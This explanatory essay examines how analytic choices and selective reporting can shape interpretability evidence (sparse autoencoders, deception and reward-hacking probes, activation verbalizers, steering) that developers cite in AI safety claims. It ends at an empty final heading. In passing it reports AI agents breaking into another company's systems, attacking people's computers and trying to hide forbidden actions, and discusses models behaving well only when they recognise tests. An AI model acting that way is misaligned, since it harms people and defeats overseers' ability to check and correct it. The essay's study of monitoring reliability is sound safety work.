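# Researcher degrees of freedom and selective reporting in developers' interpretability evidence

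## How interpretability evidence is produced and why analytic choices matter

Researcher degrees of freedom are the analytic choices left open to whoever runs a study, each of which can change the result. Selective reporting means publishing some analyses, features or examples and omitting others depending on how they came out. Psychologists and statisticians argued over both problems in the early 2010s, after good journals published a run of implausible findings. Both problems now matter for AI safety because companies that build large language models support some of their safety claims with evidence from interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. The company that built the model usually makes the measurements, chooses the analysis, and decides which results go into the system card, the safety and capability report it publishes with the model.

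### From a prompt to a measurement

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have prompted a model to write a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The numbers a model computes at a given layer while processing a token are called activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activations into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

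Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 was already considering end rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line of a couplet, before it had written any of the second. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in Claude Opus 4.6. If the model plans its rhyme, the activations at the line break should contain some trace of the plan. Activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers need a tool to find that trace.

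The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to approximate an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The approximation is a sum $\sum_i a_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the dictionary entries and nearly all the weights $a_i$ are zero. Each entry, called a feature, usually gets a short label, such as "deception", after a person or another model has inspected the text that activates it. The researcher sets the dictionary size, which is the number of features the autoencoder may learn, and the activation threshold, above which a feature counts as active. For the couplet, a researcher would hope to find a feature for rabbits, or for words that rhyme with "grab it", active at the line break.

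A sparse autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them irrelevant to safety (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). Researchers have to choose which to examine. They also disagree about whether features are the right unit to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats the autoencoder as a second model that only approximates the first, and argues that the network's own neurons are legible enough to study directly.

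A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier or direction that detects a concept in activations. The researcher gathers examples with and without the concept, finds the direction $w$ that best separates their activations, and flags new text when the score $w \cdot h$ passes a threshold. The interpretability company Goodfire built such probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies the behavior. The result depends heavily on the prompt set, the inputs researchers use to compute it. If all the examples of cheating are coding tasks and none of the honest ones are, the probe may have learned to detect code rather than cheating.

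Steering is an experiment in which researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations to see whether behavior changes, whereas a probe or a feature only provides a measurement. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behavior. For the couplet, it might run from "grab it" to a candidate rhyme, then to the words of the second line. Researchers usually argue for a circuit by altering its parts and checking that the behavior changes as predicted.

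The newest of these tools is the activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a verbalizer to turn an activation $h$ into a paragraph of text, together with a partner that turns the paragraph back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Training therefore uses reconstruction as a proxy for accuracy. The trained pairs capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, but the training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. A verbalizer may invent details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. The broad theme tends to be more reliable than the details,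 so the researchers often read the output for themes. Statements that recur over several neighboring tokens also tend to be more reliable.

At the line break in the couplet, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned rabbits. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

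This is good practice because an intervention backs up the reading. But even in such a small experiment, the researchers had to choose the layer, the token, the words to swap, the strength of the intervention and the test for a successful rhyme. A specification is one complete set of choices like these, and other specifications could well have given different success rates. The researchers suggest that the rhyming plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they used.

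### The safety claims that rest on these tools

The same interpretability tools are now used to support higher-stakes claims, such as "the model did not privately recognize that this was a test" or "no deception feature was active when the model gave this answer". Claims about whether a model recognizes tests matter because developers learn most of what they know about a model's behavior by testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested, its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

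During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbalizers to look for what they call unverbalized evaluation awareness, cases where the model represented its situation as a test without writing so. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare the readings with, so they checked whether the readings moved in the right direction. Signs of test awareness appeared more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the readings track something to do with testing, but much weaker evidence about any single transcript, and investigations often need to know about a single transcript.

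In another case from the same audit, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers followed up and found malformed training data in which prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The verbalizer's output had led to evidence that anyone with access to the data could inspect. A claim about what a model privately recognized doesn't lead to evidence of this kind, so it depends more on the analysis.

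Figures of this kind already appear in system cards. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes the disclosure as confusing and incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases one of its arguments against hidden, severe misalignment on the company's own alignment assessment, the type of exercise that used the verbalizers. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

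*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes how much Anthropic relies on these methods. Its interpretability team long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work, but over the past year it has shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.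 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They can still add some support to a safety case, and how much depends on how the analyst used them.

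### What flexible analysis does to a result

The standard demonstration that analytic choices matter comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) examined how often a researcher would find an effect in data that contained none. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. An analyst who chooses a single test in advance should therefore get a false positive in about one of every twenty analyses of such data.

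The three psychologists drew random numbers from a normal distribution, starting with two groups of 20 observations each. They then let an imaginary researcher make some ordinary choices. The researcher could use either of two correlated outcome measures or their average, and could add ten observations per group and test again if the first test was not significant. The researcher could also adjust for gender or look for an effect that differed by gender, and could run three conditions and report any two of them or all three. Over 15,000 simulated samples, the psychologists counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

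| Freedom allowed | False-positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Choice of outcome measure | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender or testing its interaction | 11.7% |
| Dropping or keeping one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four freedoms | 60.7% |

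No single researcher degree of freedom looks alarming, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. Even at the stricter 1 percent significance level, the combined false-positive rate is 21.5 percent.

The same paper reports a real experiment with an impossible result. Undergraduates who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than those who heard a control song (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040). Every statement in the short write-up was true, but it left out that there had been a third song, that participants had answered about a dozen questions, and that the experimenters had checked the results after roughly every ten people with no stopping point fixed in advance. It also left out that without a statistical adjustment for the age of each participant's father, the difference shrank and the p-value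 rose to .33.

Simmons and colleagues attribute the harm from flexible analysis to ambiguity about the right choice, combined with a wish for a particular answer, rather than to malice. They looked through roughly 30 articles to see how psychologists discard reaction times that are "too fast", and found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the desired result. Interpretability researchers make much the same kind of choice when they set an activation threshold.

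The 60.7 percent figure applies to one simulated design. It is not an error rate for interpretability, where results seldom take the form of a single significance test. Psychologists are tempted to find effects that are not there, but a developer's favorable result is often an absence, such as a deception feature that did not activate or a probe that flagged nothing. This arguably makes the problem worse, because the 5 percent convention limits false alarms but not missed detections. An absence also has many possible causes, including a badly labeled feature, the wrong layer, a threshold set too high or prompts that did not elicit the behavior.

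### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that all this applies even to people who don't try many analyses and keep the best. Let $y$ be the data and $\phi$ the full set of analytic choices. If an analyst fixes $\phi$ beforehand and computes $T(y;\phi)$, the usual error rates apply. Another analyst might compute many tests and report only the best. Gelman and Loken think the typical case lies between these two. The analyst runs a single test, $T(y;\phi(y))$, but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. This analyst can truthfully say that there was only one comparison, but the usual error rates still don't apply, because the error rate depends on what the analyst would have done with other data.

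Their best example is a pair of studies published in the same journal in the same year. One team reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink, based on comparing days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another team, studying voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Both schemes are defensible. If the first team had seen many women wearing red in the first days of the cycle, it could have switched to the second scheme and sincerely said that it was following the literature. Neither team had preregistered its study by fixing a time-stamped analysis plan before seeing the results.

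Gelman (2018) argues in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that choices made while cleaning the data matter too. Rubin gives an example that hardly looks like a choice. A researcher who expects men to have higher self-esteem than women notices that the scores are skewed and log-transforms them to suit the planned test. The transformation is sensible, but it still raises the chance of a false positive because the researcher chose it in response to the data.

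In a hypothetical interpretability example, an analyst wants to know whether a model registered that it was being tested in a batch of audit transcripts, and uses a feature labeled "being evaluated". The feature is weakly active in a third of the transcripts. Weak activations are often noise, so the analyst raises the threshold and reports that the feature is active in 4 percent. If the feature had shown no activity, the analyst would have had no reason to change the threshold and would have reported zero. Each decision is defensible on its own, and the analyst runs only one analysis either way, but the published number is low in both cases.

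Gelman and Loken concede that forking paths do little harm where real differences are large, samples are big and measurement error is small. Some interpretability results can meet the first two conditions. Turning a rabbit into a mouse about half the time is hard to attribute to chance, and a developer can run thousands more prompts at little cost, whereas a psychologist must recruit more students. Measurement error is still a problem, because if a feature's label is wrong or a verbalizer invents a detail, a larger sample reproduces the mistake with greater precision.

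### Why an outside reader is badly placed

A misleading result can come from fabrication, selective reporting or innocent flexibility. Fabrication means reporting a result that no analysis produced. In selective reporting, every result is genuine, but the analyst chooses which ones to publish based on how they came out. In innocent flexibility, the analyst may run only one analysis and report it in full, but would have run a different one had the data looked different. FORRT's *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry from an open-science teaching project, also separates intentional from unintentional practices and adds that both can have the same effect on the results.

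A reader of the finished document cannot tell whether a result was fabricated, selectively reported, or shaped by innocent flexibility. Rerunning the published analysis would expose a fabricated number but would reproduce a selectively reported one. A complete list of the analyses that were run would expose the selection. The list is little help in detecting innocent flexibility, because only one analysis was run.

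Developers also have a stake in the result, which is the second factor in Simmons and colleagues' account. A reassuring result makes it easier to release a model. But a company that depends on an internal monitor also has good reason to want to know when the monitor fails, and Anthropic did publish the 43 percent figure, which was higher than the figures for the three earlier models in the comparison. Still, even a weak or unconscious preference for a reassuring result can influence a choice between two reasonable thresholds.

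In ordinary science, other researchers can challenge published findings. Gelman and Loken could compare the two fertility studies because both were published, and any psychologist who doubted them could recruit new participants and repeat the studies. Readers of a system card for a closed model have few such options. Customers who prompt Claude receive text but never see the activations. The developer holds the audit transcripts and trains the autoencoders and verbalizers on its own model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained verbalizers for popular open models, so outsiders can study how the method behaves in general, but they cannot use it to repeat the readings from Opus 4.6. The public version of Anthropic's risk report also has redactions.

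Inviting outside investigators to visit may not give them access to the model they need to study. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, citing METR's account).

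## Listing the choices behind an interpretability result

A reviewer who cannot rerun a developer's analysis can still write out the specification behind a claim and ask for any missing entries. Suppose a system card contains this hypothetical sentence: "The deception feature stayed inactive throughout the audit, and suppressing it did not change the model's behavior." The developer's researchers had to make about a dozen choices to reach what reads like a single finding. The table below lists these choices in rough order, with one complete specification in the middle column and another in the right-hand column.

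| Choice | One specification | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The released model | A snapshot from two weeks earlier |
| Layer | Halfway through the model | Three quarters of the way through |
| Dictionary size and sparsity | 1 million features, about 80 active per token | 16 million features, about 40 active per token |
| Training seed | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
| Prompt set and contrast pairs | Audit transcripts; pairs about honesty in general | Audit transcripts and coding tasks; pairs about lying under pressure |
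| Token position | Where the feature is most active | Last token of the answer |
| Pooling over the transcript | Mean | Maximum |
| Activation threshold | 99th percentile of ordinary transcripts | 99.95th percentile |
| Steering strength | Subtract the feature's typical activation | Subtract three times its maximum |
| Ablation method | Set the feature to zero | Set it to its average value |
| Outcome metric | Share of answers containing a lie | Change in next-token probabilities |
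| Judge | One model answering yes or no | Another model using a five-point scale |

The sentence in the system card could be based on either column or a mix of both. Some of these choices matter far more than others.

### The model, the layer and the dictionary

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so the snapshot that researchers studied may differ from the one customers use. Dictionaries and probes also learn from one snapshot's activations and may fit another poorly. To account for this, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) used chat-formatted text with a public set of dictionaries from instruction-tuned models, and raw text with another public set from a model that had not yet had instruction tuning. It is safest to build the tool on the snapshot the claim is about, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Monosemanticity*,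 which studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in production. A result from a neighboring snapshot can still be useful if the developer checks that the tool works on the released model.

The choice of layer determines which stage of the model's computation researchers examine. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract features there and because that site took less computation to analyze. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, describe using a layer three quarters of the way through the model as standard practice for single-layer autoencoders, but their own method can choose any layer between one quarter and three quarters of the way through. They argue that the most relevant layer varies from token to token, in which case no single layer is right for a whole transcript.

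The choice of layer can change a probe's score a great deal. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen truthful answer above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Their rule was to use the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For one probe on Llama 3.3 70B, that was layer 4, where the probe scored 0.645 on the role-play answers. The same kind of probe scored 0.862 at layer 22. The researchers used layer 22 in their main results because the probe's developers had chosen layers by performance on a separate role-play dataset. They reported the layer 4 results in an appendix, so readers can see both scores and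 the reason for the switch.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a much smaller effect. They trained 2,000 deception probes with different combinations of settings, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7 percent of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B. It explained 5.8 percent when they repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B. But on Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. The two studies are compatible if most reasonable layers give similar results and a few bad ones do worse. So it is worth asking how a layer was chosen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) averages over every layer whose probe reaches a training loss below 0.6 (guessing would give about 0.69), so results on the evaluation data cannot influence the choice.

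Dictionary size matters most for claims that a feature was inactive. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same layer. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The general feature may then disappear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a general punctuation feature being replaced by separate features for commas, periods and question marks.

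The same thing could easily happen to deception. In a small dictionary, one feature labeled "deception" might respond to fraud, bluffing and lies about finished work. In a larger dictionary, each of these might have its own feature and label, and the feature still labeled "deception" might respond mainly to villains in novels. A researcher who looked up "deception" in the larger dictionary could accurately report that the feature was inactive on a transcript where the model lied about its work. The smaller dictionary's "deception" feature would have responded to the same activations.

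A related problem, absorption, is harder to notice. The general feature survives but stops responding to cases that a more specific feature handles. In the Matryoshka paper's example, a feature for female names becomes a feature for all female names except Lily. A deception feature with such a gap would look convincing to anyone reading the text that activates it, because that text would not include the cases the feature misses.

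Splitting can also push a feature below a fixed threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a larger dictionary may represent one direction as a sum of several features, each carrying only part of it. If a feature with activation 6 splits into three features with activation 2 each, a threshold of 3 detects the original feature but none of the three that replace it.

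The model may still have a general concept of deception despite these results. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of concepts, so the splitting reflects assumptions in the tool. Using a small dictionary doesn't solve this, because small dictionaries leave concepts out or merge concepts that tend to occur together, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own feature. Some forms of deception may well be that rare in training text.

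*SAEBench* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Individual features generally became easier to interpret and reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. No single size is correct, so it is reasonable to ask for results at two or more sizes, covering every feature related to the concept. Methods that break up a model's weights instead of its activations might eventually make this easier. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes one that used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however much capacity the researchers gave it.

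Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ, because training starts from random numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. The features that aren't shared may matter less, however. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, and that the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. A reviewer can ask whether the feature in a safety claim reappears under a second seed, because if it doesn't, the claim depends on which seed was used.

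### Prompts, tokens and thresholds

To build a deception probe, researchers often use contrast pairs, which are matched prompts that differ in the concept of interest. Natarajan and colleagues had a model repeat true facts after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained the probe to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations. They then varied the wording across 57 pairs. The choice of pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of pair explained 71.0 percent.

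On one dataset of lies about known facts, the default pair scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers picked the second pair because it did best on that dataset, so some of the gain may be luck. Across all ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689. A single replacement chosen on separate validation examples averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results averaged 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues think much of this last gain is real, because different kinds of deception call for different probes, and their experiments on synthetic data support this. Still, a developer who reported 0.797 without explaining the selection would mislead readers about how well the monitor would do on a new kind of lie.

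The choice of test prompts matters just as much. In von Klinski and colleagues' original test, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every truthful answer followed the ordinary assistant instruction, so a probe could score well by recognizing the instruction. When the researchers used the same role-play instruction for both kinds of answer, the layer 22 probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and another published probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A defensible prompt set varies the concept while holding everything else as constant as possible, and includes cases where the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer.

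Researchers then have to decide where in the text to measure. A common way to test whether a feature matters is to switch it off at one token and measure how the model's next-token probabilities change. If feature $f$ has activation $a_f$ and direction $d_f$, the researcher does this by replacing the model's activation $h$ at that token with $h - a_f d_f$. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is most active, and it is easy to overlook that this is a choice. As Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, the activations come from the dictionary, so a different dictionary can lead the researcher to a different token.

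To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six autoencoders on each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same random numbers so that a given feature would mean the same thing in each. They differed in a single reasonable setting, such as the learning rate or the number of active features per token. Any two picked the same token for only 13.9 percent of features on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 percent on Gemma-3-1B. Random picks among the tokens where a feature was active would have agreed 3.5 percent of the time on the larger model, so the agreement is better than chance but far too low for a fair comparison between dictionaries.

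Noël then measured how much of the variation in results a researcher would normally interpret as disagreement between the dictionaries about a feature. With each dictionary measured at its own best tokens, this was 7.6 percent of the total variation on the larger model and 11.9 percent on the smaller one. With all six measured at the same tokens, it fell to about zero and 2.4 percent. A different rule for picking the shared tokens gave 6.3 percent on the smaller model, so part of the improvement there depends on the rule. Using sixteen times as much text didn't fix the problem. Agreement on the best token fell from 18.1 to 10.0 percent on the larger model because there were more tokens to choose from.

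The experiment covers only two models from one family, and Noël's autoencoders were trained on far less text than commercial ones. But the dictionaries Google released have the same problem. In each of 15 pairs, the token was the same for at most 48 percent of matched features. An earlier version of the paper concluded that a feature's causal importance depends on the dictionary, but Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring at shared tokens. A developer can avoid the same mistake by choosing the token position in advance, or by measuring at several positions and reporting the range. Tokens that mark the start of the text need separate treatment. Including the first one changed the share of variance explained, a standard measure of how well a dictionary fits the model, from 0.863 to −3.5 for one released dictionary.

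A claim about a whole transcript also requires pooling, which combines the scores of its tokens into one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest average over a moving window. If a 2,000-token transcript contains a 20-token lie that scores 0.9 per token, and every other token scores 0.05, the maximum is 0.9 but the mean is only 0.0585, barely above the score of an innocent transcript. The maximum can wrongly flag a long innocent transcript, which has many chances to produce one stray high score.

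Pooling often makes little difference. In a test of hallucination detectors, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.783 for max pooling and 0.759 for mean pooling on one model, and 0.739 for both on another. The clinical triage study found that pooling mattered for only one combination of model and layer. There the autoencoder set nearly all features to zero on each token, so averages over the text were close to zero and mostly noise. A reviewer should expect pooling to matter for brief events in long transcripts, and much of the misbehavior that audits look for is brief.

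Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, show how much the activation threshold can matter in a comparison of classifiers that check text for violations of written rules. One classifier, Qwen3Guard, ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908. But at its default threshold, its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of violations it catches, was only 0.158. Changing only the threshold, using ten labeled pairs, raised the F1 score to 0.804. When the researchers reused their own probe's threshold on other kinds of text, false-alarm rates reached 77 to 94 percent.

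A second problem is that monitoring more features at once can flag more ordinary transcripts. Suppose a developer monitors 20 features related to deception and flags a transcript if any of them exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on ordinary transcripts. Each feature alone flags 1 percent of ordinary transcripts. If the features are independent, an ordinary transcript has a $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$ chance of avoiding all 20 flags, so about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts are flagged. The figure would be 1 percent if all the features flagged the same transcripts, and 20 percent if no two features ever flagged the same one.

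An audit in which 18 percent of transcripts exceeded the threshold on at least one deception feature would therefore be no evidence of deception. To lower the overall false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the developer would need to set each feature's threshold at about the 99.95th percentile, and would need tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts to estimate it reliably. The stricter threshold would also miss more real deception. The same innocuous transcripts could produce a flag rate of 1 percent or 18 percent depending on the threshold, so neither figure is informative unless the developer also reports how often the monitor catches known cases of deception at that threshold.

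### Interventions and how to score them

A claim that suppressing a feature did not change behavior depends on the steering strength $\alpha$, the multiple of the feature's direction that researchers add or subtract. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how a simplified model behaves as $\alpha$ grows and tested their predictions on eleven language models. The probability of most words related to the target concept rises to a peak and then falls. Unrelated words peak earlier, so there is a useful middle range in which the concept is prominent and the output is still varied. Above that range, the output draws on only a handful of words. The strength at which the probability peaks also varies between prompts.

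If the steering strength $\alpha$ is too small, almost any feature will appear to have no effect on behavior, and if it is too large, the model breaks down and a change in behavior is weak evidence about the concept. Templeton and colleagues used ten times a feature's maximum activation to make Claude identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, five times for a feature about transit infrastructure, and three times for one about errors in code. These settings are reasonable for a demonstration, but they differ by more than a factor of three within one paper. A defensible range starts where steering first has a detectable effect and stops where ordinary performance gets noticeably worse. Results across that range are much more informative than a result at one strength, particularly when the claim is that the behavior did not change.

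Researchers who ablate part of a model must choose what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave an early warning about this choice in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They re-examined the most studied circuit in a language model, which other researchers had found in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. In the original test, 87 percent remained.

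Miller and colleagues varied seemingly minor details of the test. They removed connections between components instead of the components themselves, replaced activations with values from a single other prompt instead of an average over many, and ablated at every token instead of at selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent. Others gave scores below zero, which would mean that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one. They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

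A tiny artificial model helps show why there may be no right answer. Its designers compiled it from a known program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries information about each character's position, and this information is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection isn't part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero removes the position information and makes the model fail, which suggests that it is. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task that the circuit is supposed to explain. They still think some choices can be wrong, and recommend, for example, that anyone who describes a circuit as a set of connections should test it by ablating connections.

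The way researchers calculate the outcome metric can change the result even after the experiment is over. Suppose the full model favors the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit alone favors it by 3 points and 2 points. Both margins total 5 points, so the circuit scores 100 percent. If a researcher instead calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging per-prompt percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the GPT-2 circuit.

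Noël gives an example in which the choice of metric reverses the conclusion. The question was whether the least frequently active features in a trained dictionary affect the model more than comparable features in a partly random one. The trained features' raw effect on the model's predictions was about 0.68 times that of the others. But switching off a strongly active feature is a bigger intervention than switching off a weakly active one. Dividing each effect by the size of the intervention changes the ratio to about 1.69. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same data. Noël sensibly recommends the second measure, but a paper could have reported only the first without including a false number.

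Researchers usually ask another language model to judge outcomes such as whether an answer was deceptive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the judge model, the prompt and the rating scale, and found that the judge model mattered most. Changing it shifted sentiment ratings by up to 0.39 points and toxicity ratings by up to 0.53. Toxicity ratings from two arbitrarily chosen judge designs differed by 0.22 points on average, more than the average effect of changing any single setting.

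Comparisons tend to hold up better than absolute scores. In *MetaSteer* (2026), three models from different companies graded the effects of steering. Their scores differed, but they ranked the steering methods in much the same order. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the main method improved results by 15.25 percent according to one judge and 15.42 percent according to another. A weaker method scored 1.50 percent with one judge and 8.08 percent with the other, and verdicts on individual answers changed with the judge and with the wording of its instructions. This is a problem for safety claims, which are often absolute. A system card is more likely to report that a model deceived users in 2 percent of cases than that it deceived them less often than another model did.

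High agreement between judges can also be misleading. If two judges each label a random 5 percent of answers as deceptive, they will agree on about 90.5 percent of answers without having detected anything, because they both call most answers honest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns about this and recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. Comparing the judges' labels with human ratings of the same answers is better still.

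### How the choices multiply

Suppose that researchers consider 5 layers, 3 dictionary sizes, 4 thresholds and 3 prompt sets, and hold everything else fixed. This seems modest, but it gives $5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 180$ specifications. Suppose also that a feature has no connection to deception, and that each specification has a probability $a$ of making it look as though it does. If the $k$ specifications are independent, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is $(1-a)^k$, so the chance that at least one passes is

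$$P = 1-(1-a)^k.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $k = 180$, this is about 99.99 percent. A researcher willing to report any specification that worked would almost certainly have something to report.

That figure is too high for any real study, because the specifications would not be independent. Neighboring layers contain similar information, and the four thresholds all apply to the same scores. If one specification gives a false positive, similar ones probably will too, so false positives cluster in fewer datasets and more datasets have none. If all 180 specifications always gave the same answer, the chance that at least one passed would be 5 percent, the same as for a single specification.

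A convenient way to express this is as the number of independent specifications that would give the same overall chance of a false positive.

| Effectively independent specifications | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 180 | 99.99% |

If the 180 specifications behave like 10 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes by luck is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. The 10 is only an illustration. A developer could estimate the actual number by randomly shuffling the labels that mark which transcripts are deceptive, running all 180 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeating this many times. If at least one specification passes in 40 percent of the shuffles, the effective number is $\ln(1-0.40)/\ln(1-0.05)$, or about 10.

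Sadhu and colleagues similarly gave random directions, which should contain no information about rule violations, the same opportunities for selection as their own probe. On their main benchmark, the random directions reached an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 that readers would normally take as the baseline. The probe's score of 0.952 is still impressive by comparison, but a score of 0.75 from the same procedure would have been only slightly better than random directions.

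The formula also gives the chance of at least one false negative, which matters more for the hypothetical sentence about the deception feature. Suppose the model really was deceptive and each specification had a 20 percent chance of missing it. With 10 effectively independent specifications, the chance that at least one shows an inactive deception feature is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent.

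## Checking how the displayed features and examples were selected

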